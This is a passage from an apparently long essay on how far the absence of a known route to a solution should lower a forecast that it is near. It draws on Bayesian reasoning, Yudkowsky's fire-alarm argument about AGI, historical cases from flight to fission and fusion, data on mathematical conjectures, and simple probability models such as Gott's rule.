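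Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, show how to calculate how strongly a clean toxicity test supports the conclusion that a drug is safe. This depends on how often the test detects a toxic drug (its sensitivity), how often it clears a safe one (its selectivity) and how probable it was beforehand that the drug was toxic. Suppose that prior probability is 50% and the test clears 95% of safe drugs. If the test also catches 90% of toxic drugs, a clean result raises the probability that the drug is safe to 90%. If it catches only 10% of them, a clean result raises that probability to 51%. So the more likely a search was to find something if it was there, the stronger the evidence from a failed search that it isn't there.

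Somebody must also have searched for a route. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) gives the example of a cabin in the snow. If the owner looks for bear tracks and finds none, that is evidence that no bear has visited. An owner who never looks learns nothing, because he will see no tracks whether or not a bear came. Looking doesn't help either if a friend in the cabin always covers the tracks up. Stephens notes that his argument shows only which way belief should move, not how far.

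Philosophers call the strict version of this condition epistemic closure. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* states it as "if p were true, then p would be known to be true", though the paper argues that some good arguments from ignorance don't need it. Hahn and colleagues pointed out that closure comes in degrees. For example, someone planning a staff picnic reports that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. This is no reason to expect Smith if nobody has replied yet, but it becomes a stronger one with each reply, and once everybody has replied, he is almost certainly coming.

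They tested whether people reason this way by asking 72 Cardiff University undergraduates to rate arguments from 0 (not convinced at all) to 10 (totally convinced). The arguments were about a library catalogue, a patient's medical notes, a train timetable and newspaper reports of a secret treaty. Each topic had four versions, which varied whether the source stated something or failed to state it and whether the conclusion was positive or negative. Each student saw one version per topic.

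Arguments from silence were always less convincing than a plain positive statement, but how much less depended on the source. When the library catalogue didn't list a book as missing, students gave an average of 6.2 to the conclusion that it was on the shelf. When the catalogue didn't list it as present, they gave only 4.0 to the conclusion that it was missing. The earlier experiment by Oaksford and Hahn found that people are also more convinced by 50 tests without a result than by one. These results show that people respond to the right factors, but not that they adjust their confidence by the right amount. Neither experiment involved forecasts.

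### How far the probability should fall

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a solution is near, meaning within ten years, and an 80% chance that it is far. If they then learn that nobody sees a route, how much they should change their forecast depends on how often people see no route when a solution is near compared with when it is far.

| No route visible when the solution is near | No route visible when it is far | New chance that it is near |
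|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 19% |
| 50% | 90% | 12% |
| 5% | 95% | 1% |

The calculation for the middle row starts with odds of 1 to 4 in favour of "near". We multiply these by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the solution is near divided by its probability if the solution is far. Here that is 50% divided by 90%, or five ninths. The new odds are 5 to 36, which is a 12% chance that the solution is near.

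Optimists and pessimists can usually agree that people seldom see a route to a distant solution, so the second column varies little. They mostly disagree about the first column, which is how often people fail to see a near solution coming. If people miss half of near solutions, a forecaster who sees no route should still give a near solution at least an 11% chance, whatever the figure for distant solutions. To go as low as 5%, the forecaster would have to believe that people see at least 79% of near solutions coming, and to go as low as 1%, at least 96%.

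Failing to see a route would justify lowering Byrnes's 50-50 odds of AGI within seven years to Bouchard's 0.1% only if people saw at least 99.9% of such solutions coming seven years ahead. Bouchard also had other reasons, which are necessary to justify a figure that low.

The second column matters in a field with many optimists. Simon and Gelernter thought they saw a route to their goals around 1960, and they were wrong about the dates. If people usually claim to see a route even when the solution is far away, a claimed route is weak evidence that the solution is near, and the lack of one is weaker evidence that it is far. Suppose people see no route in 50% of near cases and 60% of far ones. Seeing no route then lowers the forecaster's probability that the solution is near only from 20% to 17%.

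The strength of this evidence also depends on how long before a solution people see the route to it. Suppose the forecaster's 20% is spread evenly over the ten years, and people always see a route two years ahead but never earlier. Seeing no route then rules out a solution in the next two years, but the chance of one within ten years falls only from 20% to 17%. If people always saw the route eight years ahead, the chance would fall to 5%.

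### Who has to be looking

One person who can't think of a method has done only a very small search. Suppose each researcher has a 5% chance of spotting a near solution, and nobody ever spots a route that isn't there. If one researcher sees nothing, the forecaster's probability that a solution is near falls from 20% to 19%. If fifty researchers search independently and all see nothing, it falls from 20% to 2%, because there was a 92% chance that at least one of them would have spotted a near solution if it existed.

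But researchers in the same field rarely search independently, so a large field's failure can be much weaker evidence than its size suggests. They take the same courses, read the same papers and apply to the same funders, so they tend to miss the same things. If the fifty think so much alike that they amount to five independent searchers, the forecaster should lower the estimate only to 16%.

Most people in a well-funded field may also be looking for something else. An engineer who spends the year making an existing machine 10% cheaper hasn't searched for a new kind of machine, so that engineer's failure to find one isn't evidence that it is far away. The variety of a search matters as well as its size and length, because a few dozen people working on many methods may explore more possibilities than thousands working on one.

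If the people closest to a solution keep their work secret, outsiders will see no route whether or not there is one, just as you would see no bear tracks if a friend had covered them up. Outsiders can still learn something from other signs, such as hiring or spending, but only if a secret project would have to leave those signs.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

In a 2017 essay about AGI, Yudkowsky argued that big technological developments often seem decades away until shortly before they happen, even to the scientists closest to the work. He cited Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi, who each doubted that success was near and then achieved it within about three years. He thought people who said "fifty years" were mostly reporting that they didn't see how to do it, and that they would feel the same way whether the solution was fifty years away or two.

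In the table, this means that the first column is almost as high as the second, at least for outsiders. Yudkowsky gave no figures, but something like 90% and 95% would fit, and would leave the forecaster at about 20%. His thesis is therefore not an argument that AGI is near, as he said himself. People also said that flight was decades away when it really was.

Famous surprises show that people sometimes fail to see a solution that is near, but to estimate how often this happens, we also have to count the solutions that people saw coming. Ten surprises would support Yudkowsky if there were twelve breakthroughs in total, but not if there were two hundred. He did give a reason to distrust a quick count of the breakthroughs that seem to have been foreseen. People who read history already know which early signs turned out to matter, so a breakthrough can look much more predictable in a history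 book than it did in the newspapers of its time.

He also had reasons to expect the number to be high. One was that the people who know the most make the breakthrough, while most of those asked about it have only average knowledge. Another was that people judge how far off something is by how hard it would be with today's tools. He asked on Twitter how many years it takes for something the whole field could only just do with neural networks to become a week's work for one computer science student, and the most common answer was five. In a field that changes that fast, people who judge by this year's tools will tend to overestimate the distance. But better tools only help with work that people know how to begin, and it's less clear that they help anyone come up with a missing idea.

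He described a conference panel on which most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them from the audience to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody could manage within two years. After a silence, two tentatively answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best programs were getting 50 to 60% of these right, and the panellist was confident that none would reach 80 or 90% in two years. A few months later a program reached about 70%, which was faster than expected but still consistent with the forecast.

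Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panel had no model of future progress behind its long forecasts. The panel may also have hesitated because his question was hard, since it asked for the exact limit of what was possible. A person looking at a half-dug foundation can be confident that the house won't be finished by June without knowing which rooms will have walls by then. The panel's hesitation is better evidence against precise forecasts than against the view that AGI was more than two years away.

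The essay is best known for a second claim, that no sign everybody accepts will come before AGI itself. Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Five of eight groups of three did nothing. In later versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. He concluded that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, since smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire, and he predicted that AGI would have no such alarm.

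This could be true even if the first claim were false. Some people might see the route clearly ten years ahead while others dispute it until AGI arrives. A disputed sign can still be strong evidence to a forecaster, so the lack of an alarm is a reason not to wait for consensus, but it doesn't show that forecasting is impossible. Yudkowsky was making this point against people who wanted to put off work on AI safety until AGI was closer. He also predicted that shortly before AGI, sceptics would still be pointing out that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation. Many people now find that chatbots can, and they still disagree about how near AGI is. This fits the prediction that signs will stay arguable, but nobody can yet tell whether they will stay so until AGI arrives.

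### When people would see it coming

For some goals, the work needed to reach them is visible years in advance. A country can't open a long rail tunnel without years of surveys, contracts and digging, so anyone who sees no digging can safely rule out an opening next year. The same applies to any goal whose last stage is slow, expensive and public. If any fusion power station would take eight years to build in full view, and nobody has started, then none can open in the next eight years, and the forecaster's 20% falls to about 5%. Yudkowsky's number is far too high for goals of this kind.

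His examples don't refute this, because the Wrights' aeroplane was small and the first atomic pile was secret. But even a large project can succeed without outsiders expecting it. The Manhattan Project was enormous, and Yudkowsky gave a significant chance to AGI arriving in the same way, with little sign outside the project until it was done. People can also watch something being built without seeing a route to success, because they don't know whether it will work. So to use this objection, a pessimist has to show that the final stage must be long, that outsiders could observe it and that they would recognise it.

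Insiders are another exception, which Yudkowsky accepted. Three months before the first pile ran, Fermi could already see how to build it. Suppose that insiders miss 20% of near solutions and outsiders miss 80%, and that both see no route in 95% of far cases. Seeing no route should then lower an insider's probability that the solution is near from 20% to 5%, but an outsider's only from 20% to 17%.

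An outsider who could reliably find out what insiders think would do almost as well as they do, but finding out is often difficult. Insiders' money or reputation may depend on a near date, or they may have a reason to hide one, and outsiders may not know which of many competing groups is leading. Insiders can also be wrong about each other, since a researcher at one laboratory is an outsider at another. Yudkowsky thought that even insiders could rarely predict timing more than a year or two ahead. If he is right, an insider who sees no route has good evidence about next year but little about the rest of the decade.

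### Whether improbable things feel far away

People might also overrate the evidence without noticing. If events that are hard to imagine feel distant, a forecaster who can't picture a route may choose a late date without considering how often people fail to see a solution that is near. Psychologists have studied a similar idea, called construal-level theory, which holds that people experience improbability as a kind of distance, like distance in time or space, and think about distant things more abstractly.

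Wakslak (2012), in *The where and when of likely and unlikely events*, asked 39 students to imagine ten rounds of poker in one evening. At some point a player gets four of a kind, which has odds of about 1 in 4,000, and at another he gets a single pair, which is common. The students guessed in which round each hand came. Among the 37 who gave usable answers, the average guess was round 5.2 for the rare hand and 3.5 for the common one, and about two thirds put the rare hand later.

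This result is ambiguous, although it looks like the expected bias. If each hand was equally likely to come in any round, the right average for both is 5.5, so the students were almost right about the rare hand and guessed too early for the common one. They may have been thinking of Sam's first pair of the evening, which would come in the second or third round on average.

Wakslak also tested the link in the other direction, with 52 people who read about someone deciding whether to insure a rented house. When they read that very few buyers ever collect on such insurance, they put the chance of a claim at 29% for a rental a year away and 15% for one starting the next day. When they read that many buyers collect, they put it at 42% for the rental a year away and 59% for the one starting the next day. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but neither difference was significant on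 its own. Her other three experiments were about distance in space.

There is also a good reason to expect improbable outcomes to come late. The psychologist Howard Rachlin and his colleagues noted that rare outcomes take longer to turn up on average. A gambler usually waits longer for a rare jackpot than for a small prize, although the jackpot is no more likely on the hundredth play than on the first. Similarly, someone who thinks a solution is improbable in any given year is right to expect a long wait, though the solution could still come early.

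Other studies measured how distant events feel, without asking when they will happen. Mrkva, Travers and Van Boven, in *Simulational fluency reduces feelings of psychological distance*, found that holidays felt closer when people could imagine them easily. In *So Much to Do and So Little Time*, events that required more effort felt closer when there was a deadline, but further away when there wasn't. An unsolved problem has no deadline, which fits Yudkowsky's suspicion that Aaronson had turned a feeling of difficulty into a number of years. The six studies in *Looking Forward and Looking Back* found that past events seem longer ago when they are unlikely to happen again. One explanation the paper suggests is that unlikely future events also feel remote.

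Construal level theory, which underlies much of this research, has held up poorly in recent replications. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. Making an event less likely changed how abstractly people thought about it by 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Making it more distant in time had an effect of 0.08, compared with 0.92 in the original study. In a separate project, *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), 19 of 20 published studies failed to replicate.

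Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that many participants had been inattentive and that some of the materials were confusing or badly translated. They reported a new study and a reanalysis that did show an effect of time. The critics tested whether distance makes people think abstractly, not whether improbable events seem later, so Wakslak's poker result could hold even if they are right, though the only evidence for it would then be 37 students' answers to an ambiguous question.

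There is therefore only weak evidence that when people find a solution hard to imagine, they expect it later than it actually comes. None of these experiments asked anyone to predict when an unsolved problem would be solved. Some biases make predictions too early instead, such as the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. A direct test would ask people when they expect a solution and vary only how easily they can picture one, without giving them new information about the problem.

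## Inventions and open problems that looked far away

Psychology experiments can't show how often experts miss a near solution, so people who argue about this usually turn to history. They tend to choose the same stories: Wilbur Wright on flight, Ernest Rutherford on atomic energy and Enrico Fermi on the nuclear chain reaction. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, uses all three. The stories are well founded, but the short versions usually leave out how much each man already knew about how to solve the problem when he spoke.

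### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

In the usual story, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* attributes the figure to a speech Wilbur gave in Paris in November 1908, when he accepted a medal from the Aéro-Club de France. He said the experience had put him off making predictions.

Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes another version, in which Wilbur remembered predicting that men would fly one day, but not "within our lifetime". Orville remembered the prediction as "not within a thousand years". Wilbur was 34 in the summer of 1901, so his own two versions roughly agree, and people probably added the thousand years as they retold the story. All three versions are recollections, so the exact words are uncertain.

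The brothers had already worked out a good part of the solution in 1901. Their glider had flown 389 feet that summer, and they had broken the distance record. Twisting the wings to steer usually worked, but sometimes it had no effect or tipped the machine the wrong way. The glider also produced much less lift than the published tables of air pressure implied. Wilbur wrote that they looked at the time and money spent, "the progress made and the distance yet to go", and judged the experiments a failure. Like Aaronson, he argued from slow progress and apparent difficulty.

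That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel from a wooden box and tested more than two hundred wing shapes in a little over two months. Their 1902 glider, based on the results, was about twice as efficient as any earlier one. Making its fixed tail movable gave them good control as well, and in December 1902 they wrote to engine makers. So Wilbur could see what remained to be done about a year before the first powered flight on 17 December 1903, but not two years before. This fits Yudkowsky's view that even insiders can rarely predict timing more than a year or two ahead.

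Outsiders learned of it much later. According to American Heritage, by October 1905 the Wright brothers had an aeroplane that could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour, but the press and public still hadn't heard of them. They didn't fly in public until 1908.

Wilbur's pessimistic forecast could also have helped to delay flight, as can happen when forecasters are doing the work themselves. He was ready to give up in 1901, but the engineer Octave Chanute talked him out of it. Chanute thought that if the brothers stopped, it would be a long time before anyone else came as close.

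### Rutherford's moonshine and Szilard's search

In September 1933, Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who claimed we could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was "talking moonshine" (quoted in Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, *Nuclear Fission*, 1986). That month's report in the journal Nature omitted the qualification and warned people who looked to atomic transmutation for power that their hopes were "the merest moonshine" (quoted on the physics blog Backreaction, 2011).

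Rutherford's qualified claim was right. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in his laboratory, had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each collision released a lot of energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that accelerating them all took far more energy than came out. Backreaction compares this to running an engine on antimatter made in a particle accelerator.

The only method Rutherford had for splitting atoms used more energy than it released. That was a better reason for his remark than the one Yudkowsky suggested, which was how laborious it was to split atoms by hand. Yudkowsky also said the remark was about fission, which nobody discovered until the end of 1938. Rutherford's argument covers only one method, but he seems to have drawn a wider conclusion from it. Badash and colleagues write that he believed the nucleus would always absorb more energy than it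 released. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* lists Niels Bohr, Albert Einstein, Robert Millikan and Isidor Rabi among the physicists who agreed that controlled nuclear energy was out of reach.

By then, people had known for about thirty years what kind of thing was missing. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had worked with Rutherford, called the earth a storehouse of explosives that might need only a detonator to go off. He soon pointed out that in radioactivity, unlike in ordinary explosives, the break-up of one atom didn't set off the next. Rutherford once reassured a friend that if such a thing were feasible, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". This is another argument from a search that found nothing, and it is weak if the right conditions rarely arise naturally.

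The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a summary of Rutherford's speech. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, he thought of a nuclear chain reaction while crossing a London street in 1933 and patented the idea in 1934. The idea relied on the neutron, which James Chadwick had identified in Rutherford's laboratory in 1932. Neutrons have no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel them as it repels protons. If some element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, each reaction could cause two more, and nobody would need to keep supplying particles from outside.

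Szilard now had a method with one step missing, because nobody knew which element would work. According to his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he suspected in 1938 that neutrons might split indium, but gave up the search when experiments in Rochester, New York, showed that they didn't. On 21 December he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work.

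In January 1939 Szilard heard of the German chemist Otto Hahn's discovery that uranium splits when it absorbs a neutron. He cancelled the withdrawal by telegram on the 26th. Few people can have known better than Szilard what to look for, and he had looked for years, yet he gave up within weeks of the discovery he needed. He could describe the missing step exactly but still couldn't tell how long it would take to find.

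### Fermi's ten per cent

Yudkowsky wrote that in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium. The figure matches a conversation in Szilard's reminiscences. Szilard wanted to keep the possibility secret and asked Rabi to speak to Fermi, whose first response was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that uranium gave off neutrons when it split, and that a chain reaction could then be made. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said ten per cent.

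Fermi's estimate is a poor example of an expert thinking that an invention was decades away. He was estimating the chance that uranium emits neutrons when it splits, and he gave no date. A fairly simple experiment could settle the question. About a month later, on 3 March 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in a single afternoon, using a gram of radium that Szilard had rented with 2,000 borrowed dollars. Fermi's own experiment also found them.

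Fermi had thought of the idea independently and had already discussed it at a private meeting in Washington. In March he told Navy officials that a controlled or explosive reaction might be possible, though he warned that the data might not be good enough for accurate predictions. This account is from Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the US government's 1945 report on the bomb. The ten per cent figure comes from Szilard's memory of the conversation. Rabi told Fermi that ten per cent wasn't remote "if it means that we may die of it." Szilard saw the conversation as the start of a long disagreement, in which Fermi thought caution meant playing the possibility down and Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing.

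Seeing the neutrons didn't settle whether a chain reaction would work. Fermi and Szilard first tried uranium in water and thought it could sustain one, until the physicist George Placzek showed them their mistake. The water absorbed too many neutrons, but if they used less of it, the uranium would absorb more. Placzek suggested helium, which Fermi thought impractical, and in July 1939 Szilard calculated that graphite looked promising. In the summer of 1940 physicists still couldn't tell whether a chain reaction was possible. Fermi's team achieved one on 2 December 1942, less than two and a half years later.

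Badash and colleagues provide better evidence for Yudkowsky's claim than Fermi's estimate does. They studied how people reacted to fission throughout 1939, mainly in the United States, and concluded that most nuclear physicists thought its application too distant to examine carefully. These physicists expected that if anyone made a weapon, it would be the next generation. The United States dropped two atomic bombs in August 1945. The researchers' conclusion is a historical judgment about a general attitude, not a count of forecasts, but it covers many people who already knew about the crucial discovery.

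### Fusion and other late arrivals

Atomic energy had plenty of optimists too. In 1900 the American chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether bicycles would soon carry little radium lanterns. A few years later the press claimed that an ounce of radium could drive a fifty-horsepower car around the earth. Radium did light watch dials, but it never powered cars or heated homes. The claims about its stored energy were broadly reasonable, but nobody knew how to release that energy quickly. The chemist William Ramsay also warned in 1911 that there was very little radium.

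Fusion is a better comparison with fission because scientists identified the reaction early. In 1920 the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington suggested that stars stay hot by turning hydrogen into helium, and wondered whether people would one day use the same energy. Francis Aston, who had measured the atomic weights behind the idea, said in 1922 that the hydrogen in a pint of water could take the liner Mauretania across the Atlantic and back at full speed.

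At the 1955 United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, its president, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. By 1975 researchers had produced controlled fusion reactions, but nobody had a useful source of power. In December 2022, a laboratory in California ran the first experiment in which the fuel released more energy than the lasers had delivered to the target. Running the experiment still took far more energy than the fuel released, and seventy years after Bhabha's forecast there was still no commercial fusion power station.

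People working on fusion in 1955 knew much more than Szilard did in 1938. They had a proven reaction, plenty of fuel and the example of the sun, but they still had to find a machine that could hold the fuel hot and dense enough for long enough to produce useful power. Physicists achieved a chain reaction in uranium within four years of Szilard giving up, while fusion power has taken much longer than Bhabha expected. In these two cases at least, how much people already knew was a poor guide to how long the remaining work would take.

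### Hilbert's three problems

In a lecture in the early 1920s, the mathematician David Hilbert is said to have ranked three open problems by how soon people would solve them, expecting one solution too soon and another too late. He supposedly said that everyone present would probably see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than two. But he thought nobody there would live to see a proof that a certain power of root two is transcendental, meaning it isn't a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

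They were settled in the opposite order. The mathematician Kusmin proved the last one a few years later, Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis is still open.

The story isn't very well attested. MIRI took it from a 1980 book by Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham, who wrote only that Hilbert "said something like this". Erdős was a child in the early 1920s, so he was presumably repeating what he had heard. Versions also differ on the number, which is √2 to the power √2 in MIRI's and 2 to the power √2 in others. This doesn't affect the mathematics, because the second number is the square of the first, so if either is transcendental, both are.

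Even if Hilbert said exactly this, it is weak evidence about forecasting. Someone who ranked three problems at random would get the order exactly backwards one time in six. Hilbert also expected the Riemann hypothesis too early and the transcendence proof too late, so the story doesn't suggest that experts generally overestimate or underestimate how far away solutions are.

### How the stories are chosen

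People remember these forecasts because they were badly wrong. Rutherford had been discouraging about atomic energy for years. In 1914 he said that controlling the rate of radioactive decay, which H. G. Wells had imagined in a novel about atomic bombs, did "not at present seem at all promising". Hardly anyone quotes that remark, which he made 28 years before the first chain reaction.

A pessimist could have predicted every September from 1914 to 1938 that nobody would achieve a chain reaction within ten years. The prediction would have been right 19 times, from 1914 to 1932, and wrong six times, from 1933 to 1938. An optimist who always predicted the opposite would have been right those six times, and neither would have needed to know any physics. If we started counting in 1930 instead, the pessimist would have been right three times and wrong six. A forecaster's success rate can therefore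 depend heavily on which years we include, and the pessimist would have been wrong in all of the last six years, when people most needed a warning.

Retellings can also leave out important details. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website of a book about the danger of advanced AI, goes almost directly from Szilard's idea in 1933 to Fermi's "Nuts!" more than five years later. A reader could easily think that Fermi was dismissing the original idea, when he was estimating the chance that uranium gave off neutrons.

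Someone would need two lists to estimate how often informed people miss a near solution or expect a distant one too soon. The first would contain breakthroughs, with forecasts made five or ten years earlier. The second would contain goals that were still far off at a given date, with forecasts made at that date. People who didn't know the forecasts would have to choose the entries. Wilbur Wright's forecast would belong on the first list and Bhabha's on the second.

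### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

The record in mathematics is closer to systematic, since people often know when a conjecture was posed and settled. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a study by AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence relevant to AI forecasting. In 2014 the project collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when they were posed and resolved, and it updated the list in 2020.

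Many of the conjectures were still open, so averaging the waiting times for only the solved ones would have made the waits look too short, because the longest waits often haven't ended yet. The project instead used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medical research that counts each open problem for as long as people have observed it.

For example, if someone solves one of ten conjectures after 20 years, 90% remain open. Suppose two others are still open but only 30 years old, so they drop out of the count after that age. If someone solves one of the remaining seven after 50 years, the estimated share still open at 50 years is 90% times six sevenths, or 77%.

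The project found that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the data closely. Under that curve, a conjecture has about a 6% chance of being resolved in its first ten years, 16% in its first thirty and 45% in its first hundred. The curve also implies that a conjecture open for two centuries has the same 6% chance of being resolved in the next decade as a new one.

This is probably the best support so far for the objection's second premise, that if nobody knows a route, the goal is probably far away. Mathematicians who pose a conjecture often have no clear idea how to prove it. According to the curve, slightly more than half of remembered conjectures take over a century to resolve. This is well short of the 80% chance used earlier as an example of "far", but it supports the weaker claim that a solution is "not near". Still, by the same curve, people resolve about one conjecture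 in seventeen within ten years.

The main weakness is that the data cover only remembered conjectures. Many conjectures are settled within months and never get a Wikipedia article, while those that stay open for decades become famous partly for that reason. Suppose people pose a hundred conjectures and settle eighty within five years, and Wikipedia mentions only the other twenty. The typical conjecture was solved quickly, but a study of those twenty would find long typical waits. Selection can also make the waits look too short because, as Bergal notes, people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

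Bergal warns that the data for the latter hundred years contain few points and could easily be inaccurate. The project left the final point, at 750 years, out of the fit because the estimated share of conjectures still open was zero, and its spreadsheet couldn't fit an exponential curve through zero. Omitting the point makes little difference, since the curve implies that about 1% would still be open by then. The page doesn't give the sample size or separate conjectures that had a promising line of attack from those that had none.

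A past rate may also not hold in the future. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that AI models had begun to solve some of the many problems posed by Erdős. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten more mathematical advances by Astra, a model it hadn't yet released, including solutions to three more Erdős problems. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, said that such models were "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

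If AI models continue to improve, conjectures will be resolved faster than the 117-year half-life implies, even though none of them has become easier. But the first problems that AI solves are probably not typical. Some may have stayed open mainly because few people had worked on them, so solving them faster wouldn't necessarily mean that the Riemann hypothesis will be solved sooner.

### When forecasters know the method

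The conjecture data show how long people waited but not how long they expected to wait. For computer chess, we have both. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, David Levy asked participants when a program would beat the human world champion. Programs had been improving fairly steadily for two decades, so the participants had a working method and a trend to extrapolate. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

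According to MIRI, one participant named the right year, 1997, and thirteen named years from 1992 to 1995. Another 28 named years from 1998 to 2056, eleven of them 2010 or later, and one said "Never". So 29 of the 43 answers, about two thirds, were too late. The median answer was between 1998 and 2009, one to twelve years late. MIRI says people who extended the trend got almost exactly the right year.

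The respondents were mostly insiders, asked eight years ahead about a goal with a known method, yet their answers were spread over more than sixty years. So people can get the date wrong even when they know a method. The survey can't show whether people without one would do even worse, because it has no such group. It also covers only one event, so the 43 answers aren't independent tests of forecasting. If Deep Blue had lost in 1997 and no program had won until 2005, many of the answers that look too pessimistic would have looked too optimistic.

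Neither Levy's survey nor the conjecture data compare goals that had a known method with goals that had none. A study that did would have to record, at the time of each forecast, what people knew about how to reach the goal. This can be hard to reconstruct afterwards. People copied down Rutherford's prediction, for example, but not the conditions he had attached to it.

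## Probability models for problems of unknown difficulty

A forecaster without a good record of similar problems still usually knows how long, or how hard, people have tried to solve this one without success. Several simple models turn that fact into a probability. They show how much we can learn from the failure alone and how much of a forecast has to come from other sources.

### Equal chances for every doubling

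Suppose the smallest plausible value of Owen Cotton-Barratt's difficulty threshold is x and the largest is y, and we give every doubling between them the same probability. The chance of success by the time people have spent z is then

log(z/x) / log(y/x).

The chance of success so far is the share of the doublings between x and y that people have covered. If x is 1 unit and y is 1,000,000, there are about twenty doublings. Spending 1,000 units covers ten of them, so the chance of success by then is 50%.

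Suppose people have spent 1,000 units and failed. This rules out every threshold up to 1,000 and leaves about ten doublings, so the chance that the next one, from 1,000 to 2,000 units, will solve the problem is log 2 / log 1,000, or about 10%. The lower bound x no longer affects the calculation. If people keep failing, the chance for each doubling rises because fewer doublings are left, and after 32,000 units it is 20%. But each doubling also takes twice as many units as the one before, so the chance that one more unit will solve the problem falls from about 1 in 7,000 to about 1 in 110,000.

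The upper bound strongly affects the estimate. After the same 1,000 units of unsuccessful effort, the chance of solving the problem by the time effort doubles is 30% if the largest plausible threshold is 10,000 units, and 5% if it is a billion.

As the wine and water puzzle showed, ignorance alone can't justify giving equal probability to each doubling of difficulty. Cotton-Barratt's Global Priorities Project post gives a more practical reason. If someone doesn't know a problem's difficulty even to within a factor of ten, their probability distribution will usually be a wide, smooth hump on a logarithmic scale, and a flat line is a fair approximation to the hump's middle. In the post's example, the line is never off by much more than a factor of two over the central range.

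To get a date from this model, we also need to know how fast people will spend. A field that has spent 50 units a year for twenty years will take twenty more years to double its total at that rate, so it has a 10% chance of success in that time. If its total spending doubles every five years instead, it has the same 10% chance within five years.

### The Lindy–Gott rule

Another model needs no upper bound. Suppose a problem has been open for t years, and we have no reason to think that we are near the beginning of the wait or near the end. The share of the whole wait that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The problem will stay open for at least s more years only if that share is below t/(t + s), and the probability of this is t/(t + s). So the chance of success within s years is

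s / (t + s).

People call this Gott's rule, after the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, or Lindy's law, which Scott Alexander has applied to AI paradigms. Setting the formula equal to one quarter gives s = t/3, so the 25th percentile of the further wait is a third of the wait so far. The median is t and the 75th percentile is 3t. For a problem that has been open for 60 years, these are 20, 60 and 180 years. The average further wait is infinite, because very long waits are too probable for the average to converge.

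The rule assumes that we look at the problem at a random moment. If a problem takes forty years to solve, the rule's median forecast is too early when applied in the first twenty years and too late when applied in the last twenty. For example, Frederick Soddy made his remark about a detonator in 1903, 39 years before the first chain reaction. If someone had started counting then, the median forecast would have been too early until about 1922 and too late after that.

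These errors balance out if people are equally likely to apply the rule at any point in the wait. In practice they probably apply it more often when a field is exciting. When most people use it, the rule is therefore too pessimistic if the excitement comes late, as it did with fission, and too optimistic if it comes early. For example, Arthur Eddington wondered in 1920 about using the energy of the stars, so someone applying the rule in 1955 would have put the median date for fusion power 35 years later, in 1990.

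### The Pareto model

The Lindy–Gott rule is one case of a wider family, the Pareto distributions. In these, the chance that a problem stays open for s more years is t/(t + s) raised to a power α, called the shape parameter. With α = 1 we get the Lindy–Gott rule, and a larger α makes early success more likely. The chance of success in the next year is roughly α/t, so it falls as the wait grows. After 60 years without success, the forecasts are:

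| Shape parameter α | Success within 10 years | 25th percentile of further wait | Median further wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4% | 47 years | 180 years |
| 1 | 14.3% | 20 years | 60 years |
| 2 | 26.5% | 9 years | 25 years |

We can't tell which row to use from sixty years of failure on one problem. Cotton-Barratt hoped to estimate α from a very broad class of solved problems, but leaving out the unsolved ones would make α too high. A Pareto distribution may also be the wrong model. The record of mathematical conjectures, for example, fits a constant yearly chance of being solved instead.

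The model applies to resources as well as years. With α = 1, it gives a 50% chance that doubling the total effort so far will solve the problem, which can be optimistic. A model that assigns equal probability to each doubling of effort, up to the largest plausible threshold, gives 50% only if that threshold is four times the effort so far. Someone who thinks that a problem could easily need a thousand times the effort so far should use a much smaller α, about 0.15.

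### Predicting when the route becomes clear

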